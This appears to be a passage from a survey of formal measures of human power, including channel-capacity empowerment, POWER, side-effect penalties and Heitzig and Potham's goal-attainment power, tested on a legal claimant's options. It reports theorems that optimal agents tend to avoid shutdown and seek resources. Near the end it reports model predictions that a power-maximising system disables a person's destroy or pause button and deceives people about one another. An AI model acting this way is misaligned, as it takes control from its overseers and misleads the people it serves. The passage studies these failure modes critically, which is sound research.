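| Situation | Empowerment, exact amounts recorded | Empowerment, only the kind of outcome recorded | Suppes's entropy of choices |
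|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.49 |
| B, duplication | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
| C, unreliability | 0.085 | 0.085 | 1.49 |
| D, steering | 1.585 from actions, 0.22 from wishes | 1.585 from actions, 0.22 from wishes | 0.57 |
| E, revocability | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.49 |

If the description of the world includes the exact payment, A scores log₂ 3 and B scores log₂ 6, so duplication counts as a gain of one bit. If the description includes only the kind of outcome, all six offers lead to the same state and the score falls to 0.

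When her options are unreliable, the claimant can make the three outcomes equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1.585 bits. Once her action is known, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain, because its three possible outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.085 bits, which is equivalent to having about 1.06 reliable options. Empowerment therefore falls even though the number of options doesn't, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. Her score drops by about 95%, while her chance of getting what she wants drops from 1 to 1/2, and would still be 1/3 if her action made no difference. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Capacity describes how much information a channel can carry over many uses, and the claimant has only one case.

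Suppes's entropy of choices doesn't fall in C, because people can still file whichever claim they like. If we applied the formula to outcomes instead, the score would rise from 1.49 to 1.58 bits, since random errors make outcomes more varied. F and empowerment subtract the uncertainty due to chance, so noise doesn't count as freedom.

For steering, the result depends on where the channel starts. Salge and colleagues specify that whoever chooses the actions is free to choose any of them, so the standard calculation ignores the system's influence and gives 1.585 bits. The claimant gets a hearing only 20% of the time when she wants one, and a channel that starts from what she wants has a capacity of 0.22 bits. This calculation treats her wishes as given, so it would not show a loss if the system changed what she wanted.

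Revocability does not affect a person's empowerment if the AI system is certain to leave the appeal and the court open, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate empowerment by averaging over what the system is likely to do. If the system had a 20% chance of closing both routes and leaving her with a settlement, her score in E would fall to 1.05 bits. If it were certain to close them, her score would be 0. Like Sher's measure, empowerment takes the other party's behaviour as given and does not reflect a power that party leaves unused.

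### How far ahead, and which differences

These results can depend on how many steps ahead the designer chooses to look and what they include in the description of a state.

With a horizon of one step, someone in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as someone in an open field, because each can move one step in any direction. With a very long horizon, an agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so all positions score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one position to another. The claimant might score 0 with a horizon of a week if the office takes a month to act on anything she files. A horizon of several years might add options such as suing after a failed appeal.

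An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows that an agent's empowerment depends on what its sensors record. The agent could push a box around a grid. When its sensors recorded only its own position, its empowerment was the same everywhere. When they also recorded the box's position, its empowerment was higher near the box, although its actions had the same effects as before.

A more detailed description can also give trivial influence a very high score. The post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent can gain a great deal of influence over what it perceives by standing in front of a mirror or using a computer command that repeats whatever it types. The post proposes measuring influence on the state of the world instead. But suppose the benefits office gives the claimant a comment box, and the state includes what she writes in it. If she can write any of 1,000 comments,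 the box alone gives her about 10 bits, more than six times as much as the appeal, the court and the settlement together, even if nobody reads the comments.

### Empowerment as an objective for AI

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should act to maintain or increase the empowerment of the people around it. They are responding to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, and they doubt a robot could reliably interpret a word like "harm". To calculate a person's empowerment, the robot needs to know only what she can do, what she can perceive and how her actions affect the world. Death reduces her empowerment to 0, so the robot needs no separate instruction to keep her alive.

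In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can get past, and low when it stands so close to her that it restricts her movement. A robot that maximised this score would therefore block the laser and otherwise keep out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go. Salge and Polani present this as a heuristic, not a complete account of how robots should behave. With a short horizon, for example, the robot would resist rules, such as environmental laws, that restrict people now to prevent damage later.

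*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the much stronger claim that a safe AI system only has to empower people, and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, health and wealth, so people with very different values have similar reasons to want power. Empowering people would also avoid locking in today's values by mistake, since they could use their power for whatever they come to care about.

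The argument assumes that more channel capacity means more ability to achieve one's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it need not. In their example, a person has three steps in which to reach one of four goals, and a robot chooses which of two interfaces works:

- The first lets her flip any one of seven switches at each step, or none. The switches have nothing to do with her goals. She has 8 choices at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits.
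- The second lets her move to any of the four goals. She can reach one of them at the first, second or third step, or never, which makes 13 possible histories and gives 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the switches and leave her unable to reach any of her goals. This calculation counts whole histories, but the order is the same if only the final state matters, with 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 for the goals. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit. The claimant's comment box has the same effect.

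The post acknowledges a related problem. Some sequence of keystrokes would give its reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation treats that money as already within reach. Similarly, some letter might win the claimant's appeal, but that is of little use to her if she cannot find out what to write. The post suggests considering only states that a person could realistically reach, given her limited ability to work things out.

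Another difficulty is that people often want to use up their options. Before the claimant acts, she has 1.585 bits of influence over her case. Once she has appealed, sued or settled, she has none, because she has no choices left to make. A system that maximised her empowerment over the case at every moment would do best to stop her from ever deciding. A person can sensibly value being able to jump off a cliff without ever jumping, but a system that treated someone else's options the same way could prevent them from doing anything irreversible, however much they wanted to.

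A system that maximises a person's empowerment may also fail to distinguish giving her resources from making her crave power. It could spend a month earning money for her, or it could spend the month changing her personality until she cared about little except money and influence, which she might then acquire herself. In either case she could reach more states, so her empowerment score would rise.

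Whether the second method, making her more ambitious, raises her score depends on how the score is calculated. If the horizon is long enough to include everything she could acquire, changing her desires adds nothing to her present score, because the maximum already covers what she could do if she were more ambitious. With a shorter horizon, her score rises once she has acquired more. If the designer counts only states she is likely to reach, making her more ambitious can raise her score at once. A very capable system might find it easier to earn the money itself than to manipulate her, but the objective would still include no penalty for changing her personality.

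## POWER: the average value a person could attain

Channel-capacity empowerment can be high even if a person's influence is useless to her. POWER, a later measure from reinforcement learning, avoids this by averaging how well she could achieve many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study whether AI agents would seek power, but the formula applies equally well to people.

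### From rewards to POWER

The calculation starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, which depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to spend one step there. Later rewards are again discounted by a factor of γ per step. The rest takes four steps:

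- Choose a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which represents a possible goal.
- For each reward function R, find V*(s), the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any way of acting can achieve from state s.
- Subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the person cannot control where she already is.
- Average the result over the distribution and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the total would otherwise tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

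In one line,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Suppose the rewards of different places are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Someone who can never leave her home town has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of one place. If she can also move to a second town and stay there, her POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If she can visit the second town but must return home after each visit, her POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

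For a single choice with a permanent outcome, the discount factors cancel, and POWER is the average over reward functions of the highest reward that any option in the set offers. This is the flexibility formula of Kreps and Arrow, with reward functions in place of future selves. The link comes from comparing the formulas, since Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Kreps derives a list of future selves from a person's ranking of sets, whereas anyone calculating POWER has to choose a distribution over reward functions first.

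*Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* shows that the same rankings of sets could also come from someone who is unsure which options will still be available when she chooses. The claimant may value having both an appeal and a court because she is unsure which she will want, or because she fears that one of them will close.

### The five situations

The table assumes that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, except that in the last column all six settlements have the same reward.

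| Situation | POWER, all rewards independent | POWER, settlements share one reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B, duplication | 0.857 | 0.5 |
| C, unreliability | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| D, steering | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E, revocability | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average of the highest of n independent rewards is n/(n + 1), so A scores 3/4 and B scores 6/7, and duplication looks like a gain. If the settlements share one reward, B offers only one draw, and its score falls to 1/2. The ranking therefore depends on the reward distribution, much as the earlier rankings depended on judgements of similarity or preference. Suppose the settlements share a reward with probability q, which the definition of POWER does not determine. B then scores 0.857 − 0.357q, so duplication counts as a loss only if q is above 0.3.

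In C, each action gives the claimant a quarter of the sum of all three rewards plus a quarter of the reward she aimed for. Her score is therefore 1/4 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 0.75 = 0.5625. This is close to the 0.5 she would score with no choice at all. That score is not 0 because POWER includes the value of what she gets as well as her influence over it. Oberman rejects POWER partly for this reason, since he wants to measure steering and not luck.

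Steering again has no effect on the score, because V* assumes the best choice for each goal. If the score used the claimant's actual behaviour instead, it would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.

If there were a 20% chance that the system would close both the appeal and the court, the score for E would fall to 0.7. If the closure also changed what she was likely to want, the calculation would need a separate distribution of goals for each case, as in the formula of *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013).

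### What the theorem says

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually have more POWER. One state offers more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after swapping the labels of some states. Any distribution over reward functions within fixed bounds can be rearranged by changing which states get which rewards. Among the arrangements that give the two states different POWER, the state with more options has more POWER in at least half.

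A related theorem shows that if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other, then entering the larger part tends to be optimal in the same sense. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over time will therefore avoid dying. Such an agent will also usually avoid being shut down if shutdown is a state it can never leave.

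These results assume a finite number of states, an agent that knows which state it is in and acts optimally, and an environment with the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The claimant's case shows how weak a claim about "most" distributions can be. If the six settlements are separate states, B contains a copy of A, so the theorem applies in favour of B. In one distribution, the settlements share one reward and the appeal and the court each have their own. Rearranging the eight outcomes gives 28 versions of it, one for each pair of outcomes that could have their own rewards. B has more POWER in 15 of them, A has more in 3, and they tie in 10. The theorem holds, but A has more POWER in the original distribution, which is the only one of the 28 where the settlements are alike and the two remedies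 differ.

### The dispute over the prior

The chosen distribution over rewards is often called the prior, and Oberman describes it as the "known weak point" of power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more specifically that counting rearranged rewards is weak evidence of how an actual agent will behave. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two values, we get a person who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime, but the original person is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that an AI system that can learn values, if trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, need not be at much risk of having its values rearranged either.

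Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make a system harmless by offering it Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated system would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but then the number of states no longer indicates what the system will do.

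The objection about behaviour matters less when POWER measures human power. The distribution can then express which goals the claimant's options should serve and how much each goal should count, so it doesn't need to predict what she wants. But Dreamland is still a problem, because it is a larger version of the claimant's six settlements, and a measure that treats every state as a separate source of value will count either as a gain.

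Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that agents tend to seek power, with fewer assumptions about their goals. Tarsney considers agents with random goals, assuming that every rearrangement of values among outcomes is equally likely, that no range of goals is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If one position gives such an agent every lottery over outcomes that another does, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

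But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can reliably predict such choices. The proof can be adapted to the claimant. Suppose one office lets her rule out one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets her raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If two outcomes are worth 1 to her and the third is worth 0, she can expect 1 from the first office and 0.8 from the second. If only one outcome is worth 1, she can expect 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. The symmetry assumption cannot settle the comparison, because it allows both cases. With independent uniform rewards, POWER ranks the first office slightly higher, by 0.625 to 0.6, but that ranking depends on the choice of distribution.

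Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. Their theorems apply even to a distribution that puts all its probability on a single reward function. They accept that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but think it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that agents with almost any goals would want a position of nearly absolute power, unless they already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a lot to gain that power.

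For measuring disempowerment, the most useful reply is that the prior cannot reverse any comparison that Oberman's prior-free order settles. For instance, no distribution can rank C above A. But the order leaves A and B unranked, so their ranking by POWER depends on the prior. A report that POWER had risen or fallen after a change between A and B would therefore also need to show how the result varies with the prior.

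### Penalising lost options

Two related measures compare what is attainable before and after a change. Researchers designed them to stop AI systems from causing side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room, without listing everything to avoid.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward when its actions make states harder to reach. In the simplest version, the reachability of a state is the highest probability with which the system could ever get there. The penalty is

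the average over all states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0).

Increases in reachability count as 0. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one, whereas a penalty based only on whether the system can return to the baseline would be the same for both.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a list of additional reward functions. The penalty for an action is proportional to

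the sum over these reward functions of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|.

The attainable utility preservation penalty is essentially relative reachability if it uses one reward function for each state and ignores gains in attainable value. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because a system that disabled its off switch would increase the value it could attain.

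The reward functions can be random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one small grid world. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single one prevented many side effects in larger environments. This suggests that the choice of goals matters less when a change affects many goals at once, as breaking a machine does. These results are weaker evidence about losing access to a court, which may matter a great deal for a few goals and not at all for others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method also provides no principled way to set the penalty's strength and no guarantee about how often the system will violate a safety target.

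Both penalties protect what the system can do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) justifies this on the grounds that people may later want the system to perform other tasks in the same environment. But as Heitzig and Potham point out, neither penalty measures what humans can do. Suppose an AI system closes the appeal and the court with a command that only it can reverse. It can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability gives little or no penalty, although the claimant has lost two of her three remedies.

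If we calculate relative reachability for the claimant over the three kinds of outcome, the loss is 2/3 in B and 1/2 in C. There is no loss in D or E if we assume that she acts in the best way for each goal and that the system leaves the routes open. If we list all eight outcomes separately, the loss in B is 2/8, because the five extra offers count as 0. Near-copies therefore cannot turn the loss into a gain, but they can make it look small. For example, with 98 settlement offers, the loss in B would be 2/100.

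How the measure should treat gains in power depends on whose power it covers. Penalising gains in a system's own power discourages it from resisting shutdown, but the same penalty applied to the claimant's power would discourage it from finding her a lawyer. *Be Considerate* (2021) instead adds a term to the system's reward that depends on how well others in the environment can expect to do in future. To calculate any such term, the system needs a model of what other people can do, which it cannot learn just by trying out its own actions.

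The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the system may take the dish away to prevent the customer from eating it, which is irreversible. For the same reason, a system that protected all the claimant's original options might stop her from settling. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which leaves her free to settle. However, doing nothing is a poor baseline after people's skills have declined, because the comparison will not show what they could previously do without the system.

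## A measure of human power derived from axioms for AI systems

Calculating POWER requires a distribution over rewards and the assumption that people always act in the best way for their goals. Heitzig and Potham instead list goals that a person might have and predict how well she would do at each, allowing for her mistakes. They combine the results into one number, her goal-attainment power, and use axioms to choose the formula, much as Pattanaik and Xu used axioms to arrive at counting options. They want AI systems to maximise human power, so they also need rules for combining the power of different people at different times.

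### Goals and the chance of attaining them

A goal is the set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. "Be at the coast" is the set of all states in which she is at the coast, whatever the weather. The AI system works from a list of possible goals and does not try to find out which ones people actually have, because goals change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. An axiom called coverage requires every state to belong to at least one goal on the list.

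The system also needs a world model, which gives the probability that people's actions and its own lead from one state to another, and a model of how each person would act if she had a given goal. The behaviour model can include habits, social norms and errors. Her capability for goal g in state s, written C(s, g), is then

- 1 if s already belongs to g,
- 0 if the process has ended in a state outside g, and
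- otherwise γ times the expected capability at the next step, for some γ between 0 and 1.

A person's capability to attain a goal is the probability that she attains it, discounted for delay. Suppose a traveller wants to reach the coast, which is two steps away, and the bus she would take runs 80% of the time. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per step, her capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

This formula satisfies six axioms. They require, for example, that her capability to attain a goal be 0 only if she has no chance of attaining it, and that until she attains it, this capability depend only on the capabilities she may have at the next step and their probabilities. Other formulas also satisfy all six axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose this one because it is the simplest.

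### Seven axioms and one formula

The axioms for combining capabilities are more restrictive. They lead to

power(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. | With the next two axioms, a sum with one term per goal |
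| Strict increase | Power rises continuously with each capability. | As above |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which ranks higher. | As above |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal she cannot attain changes nothing. | The same rule for every number of goals, with a term of 0 for an unreachable goal |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Terms that rise ever faster as capability rises |
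| Delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor does not change a ranking. | Each term is a power of the capability, with an exponent ζ above 1 |
| Composition additivity | Power over two unrelated matters adds up. | The logarithm |

The last axiom sets the unit of measurement to the bit. Someone who can combine any of four meals with any of eight films has 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. For one person, the logarithm affects only the scale, since the sum inside it gives the same ranking.

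The exponent has a larger effect. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four capabilities of 1/2, and so log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

Reliability preference has more objectionable consequences than this example suggests. Suppose an AI system raises the claimant's chance of getting a settlement when she wants one from 0.6 to 0.9, and lowers her chance of getting a court hearing when she wants one from 0.5 to 0.2. The sum of the squares rises from 0.61 to 0.85. Neutrality rules out giving the court hearing extra weight, even though she has lost most of her access to a court.

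### What the formula shares with counting

If a person can attain k goals for certain and has no chance of attaining any others, her power is log₂ k, ignoring discounting. The measure therefore ranks such cases as the cardinality ranking does.

In these cases, its axioms imply those of Pattanaik and Xu. Neutrality implies no-choice indifference, strict increase implies simple expansion monotonicity, and independence implies strong independence. But neutrality is a much stronger assumption than no-choice indifference. It makes all lists of the same length tie, whereas Pattanaik and Xu assume this only for single options and prove it for larger sets. Strict increase then ranks longer lists higher, so anyone who finds counting absurd has to reject neutrality or change the list of goals.

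A good list of goals can exclude worthless options. The useless switches in the example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add nothing to a person's goal-attainment power if no listed goal involves them. But someone has to write the list, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may appear in many more variations than others. To avoid choosing goals, they suggest making every state a goal. The switches then count, and, as under empowerment, they give the person more power than the interface that lets her reach her actual goals.

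*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, advised against goals consisting of a single state because they behave badly when a model becomes more detailed. For example, the claimant's measured power can change when the model adds details she doesn't care about. In A, she can bring about three outcomes for certain, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Suppose the model now also records which of two clerks signs the settlement, and chance decides between them. One certain outcome becomes two with a probability of 1/2 each, and with ζ = 2 her power falls to log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits. If the model instead records the colour of the envelope, which she can choose, her power rises to 2 bits.

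### The five situations

The table uses ζ = 2 and no discounting. In the first column of figures, each of the eight possible outcomes is a goal. In the second, the goals are the three kinds of outcome. The third adds the goal of keeping the case undecided, which her starting position already satisfies.

| Situation | Each outcome a goal | Each kind of outcome a goal | Kinds of outcome, plus "undecided" |
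|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 1.585 | 1.585 | 2 |
| B, duplication | 2.585 | 0 | 1 |
| C, unreliability | −0.415 | −0.415 | 0.807 |
| D, steering | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1.057 |
| E, revocability | 1.585 | 1.585 | 2 |

Duplication again looks like a gain if each settlement is a separate goal and a loss if all the settlements serve the same goal. Using broader goals does not always solve the problem. If every non-empty set of the eight outcomes counted as a goal, B would still rank above A, with 7.98 bits to A's 7.81.

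Unreliability gives her three capabilities of 1/2, so the sum is 3 × 1/4, whose logarithm is negative. This can happen only because the coverage axiom doesn't hold in the first two columns, where her starting position belongs to none of the goals. With coverage, she has always attained at least one goal already, so the sum is at least 1 and power cannot fall below 0.

Under this measure, steering is a large loss because the behaviour model includes her tendency to follow the advice. She always gets a settlement if she wants one, but gets a hearing only 20% of the time when she wants one, which gives log₂(1 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.111. POWER, relative reachability and the usual calculation of empowerment all miss this loss.

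The order of B and C in the second column is harder to defend. She scores lower in C, where she has an even chance of getting whatever she wants, than in B, where she gets a settlement regardless of what she wants. If she were in C and an AI system could not make the three remedies reliable, it would raise her measured power by abolishing all three and imposing a settlement, because one certain outcome scores 0 bits. Including the "undecided" goal does not change this order. The order reverses only if ζ is below log₂ 3 (about 1.58). POWER also ranks C above B when all settlements have the same reward.

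The axioms allow any ζ above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly for symmetry. A person has log₂ k bits if she fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, and 0 if the outcome is fixed. If chance alone decides, with equal probabilities, she has −log₂ k bits exactly when ζ is 2. However, this argument also uses goals that leave out the starting position. Once the list satisfies coverage, no score is negative, so the symmetry disappears.

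Revocability does not affect the claimant's power if she behaves as in A and the system leaves the routes open. If there were a 20% chance that the system would close both and leave her with a settlement, her power in the first two columns would fall to 1.19 bits. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham also let an unused power matter by modelling people as planning for the worst action that the system has not ruled out. They did this to give the system a reason to make commitments. Whether the claimant wants to appeal or to sue, she then expects the system to block her whatever she does, so she chooses among her three actions at random. Her power in E is log₂(1 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.29 bits, even if the system never closes anything. If it bound itself to keep both routes open, her power would return to 1.585 bits. Unlike Oberman's guaranteed value, this calculation uses the worst case only to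 predict what she does, not what happens to her.

### How it relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is at least as high as channel-capacity empowerment if one person makes a single choice, each outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1, and she always picks the action most likely to attain her goal. Her power is then log₂ Z, where Z is the sum of the highest probabilities she can give each outcome. No action can make an outcome more likely than its highest probability, so every action's distribution of outcomes differs by at most log₂ Z bits from the distribution proportional to these highest probabilities. Channel capacity cannot exceed the largest of these differences. In C, for instance, Z is 1.5, so her power is 0.585 bits, while her empowerment is 0.085 bits.

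Without these conditions, her power can be lower than her empowerment. With ζ = 2, for example, her power in C is −0.415 bits. The general theorem therefore compares her power with the mutual information minus ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains once her action is known. In C, this is 0.085 − 1.5 = −1.415 bits. The inequality also fails if she makes mistakes or follows bad advice. In D, her power is 0.485 bits even with ζ = 1, but her empowerment is 1.585 bits because it is calculated from her actions.

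Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures in the other direction. If a person can attain nearly every goal she might have, an observer can tell from what happens which goal she was pursuing. They use the term "goal revelation" for how much the observer could learn about her goal. Goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees a minimum level of empowerment.

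High empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain her goals. Suppose an AI system secretly swaps the forms for appealing and suing, so that each starts the other procedure. The claimant's actions still determine the outcome, so her empowerment is still 1.585 bits. But if she does not know about the swap, she can attain only the settlement, so her goal-attainment power is 0. Goal revelation, like empowerment, does not fall, because an observer could still work out what she wanted.

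To see how much the measures differ without such tricks, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chose among eight actions with five possible outcomes. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, and average goal-attainment power, with ζ = 1, was 1.228 bits. The rank correlation between the two was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is probably a favourable test, because every outcome was a goal.

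### Combining the power of different people

An AI system that empowers one person may disempower others. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, point out that earlier work on empowering assistants assumed a single person in isolation, although homes and hospitals contain many. Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power into

aggregate power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power), with ξ greater than 0.

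If ξ is 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2 and someone with 2 bits adds 1/4, so the sum depends mostly on the people with the least power. The axioms include anonymity, meaning it doesn't matter who has which amount of power, and a condition that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Delay invariance leaves three families of formulas, and either of two further axioms selects this one. The first is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. The second is that some losses to one person can't be made up for by any gain to another.

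A corollary is that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k other people from 1 bit each to any level, however high, cannot make up for reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, gains to one other person cannot make up for the loss, but gains to two can. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which means aggregate power has increased. To rule this out for any group drawn from eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

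The preference for equality applies to bits of power, not to money. If power rises in proportion to money, the system divides money equally. But if one unit of money yields 1 bit of power and half a unit yields only a quarter of a bit, then with ξ = 1 the system gives the whole unit to one of two people.

The formula also has the odd implication that aggregate power falls whenever somebody is born, even somebody with a great deal of power, because every person adds a positive amount to the sum. Aggregate power rises when somebody dies, if the calculation then drops them. In very large settings, Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human.

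Heitzig and Potham use two more sets of axioms to combine aggregate power over time and across uncertain futures. The axioms permit several formulas, and they choose those that favour steady power over uneven power and certain power over uncertain power. The resulting system usually takes the actions that score best but sometimes takes others, as a precaution, because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power. They also mention the option of letting a system pursue other objectives as long as it does not reduce long-term human power, though this constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

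### When fewer options are better

Unlike most freedom rankings, goal-attainment power can fall when a person gets more options, because she may choose the wrong one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, each of k options attains a different goal, and a person picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how rational she is. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if β is very high she almost never makes a mistake. Her power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). If β and ζ are both 2, this is 6.4. She has 0.89 bits with three options, 1.09 with six and only 0.65 with twenty. A system that maximised her empowerment would offer her as many options as it could.

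This seems sensible for a menu of near-identical insurance plans, but the same formula can justify giving someone no choice at all. With ζ = 2, two options give her more measured power than one only if she would pick the right one more than about 71% of the time. Below that, a system would increase it by choosing for her, even though it does not know which of the two she wants. Whether she keeps an appeal then depends on the system's estimate of her rationality, and a system that underestimates people's rationality will take options away from them.

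### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham derive further predictions from small models, some of them reassuring. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the system asks her to confirm the order once before acting. The system also gains from committing itself in advance, for example by labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Asking again keeps her options open for longer, but the system eventually obeys because otherwise she could not reach her goal.

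Other predictions are less welcome. In one model, a person has a button that pauses the system and another that destroys it, but the system can disable either one. The buttons give her some power, but she loses the system's help for a while if she pauses it and for good if she destroys it. For most values of the parameters, the system disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to use the buttons too often or she gains too much from its help. If she has 100 bits of power with the system and 90 without it, the system leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. If she had only 80 bits without it, the threshold would be about 1 in 24.

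This is a serious problem for an objective meant to prevent disempowerment. People's unassisted skills may decline as they rely on the system, which widens the gap between their power with it and without it. The system then has more reason to prevent them from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small probability, at every step, that it will break down or start working against people, so that it has a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

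The system may also deceive people. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both defect, each attains her goal with probability 1/6. If only one defects, she succeeds for certain and the other has a chance of 1/3. If both cooperate, each has a chance of 3/4. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what she expects the other to do, so with correct beliefs one defects and the other cooperates. The system can increase measured power by convincing each that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lowers the sum in the formula for aggregate power from 10 to about 3.6, which is a large gain in measured power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about one another and what it predicts.

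In another example, the system opens boxes of switches and hands over the ones whose labels people can read. It keeps the larger number that remain, because handing them over would take time and give people nothing they can use. The system ends up with more power than the person it is helping. The objective has no term for the system's own power, so it would not reflect people's loss of power relative to the system if they could still attain as many goals as before.

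Heitzig and Potham tested a simple version of the system in 2025. A robot and a simulated person shared a small grid, and a locked door separated the person from part of it. Every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This is a proof of concept for helpfulness, but the grid had only one person, no buttons and nobody to deceive, so the experiment could not test the rule for combining people's power or the worrying predictions.

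### Estimating power from a model of the world

Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating these quantities and testing the approach in larger settings. They also call for independent attempts to break it. They warn that errors in the world model or the list of goals could lead a system to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

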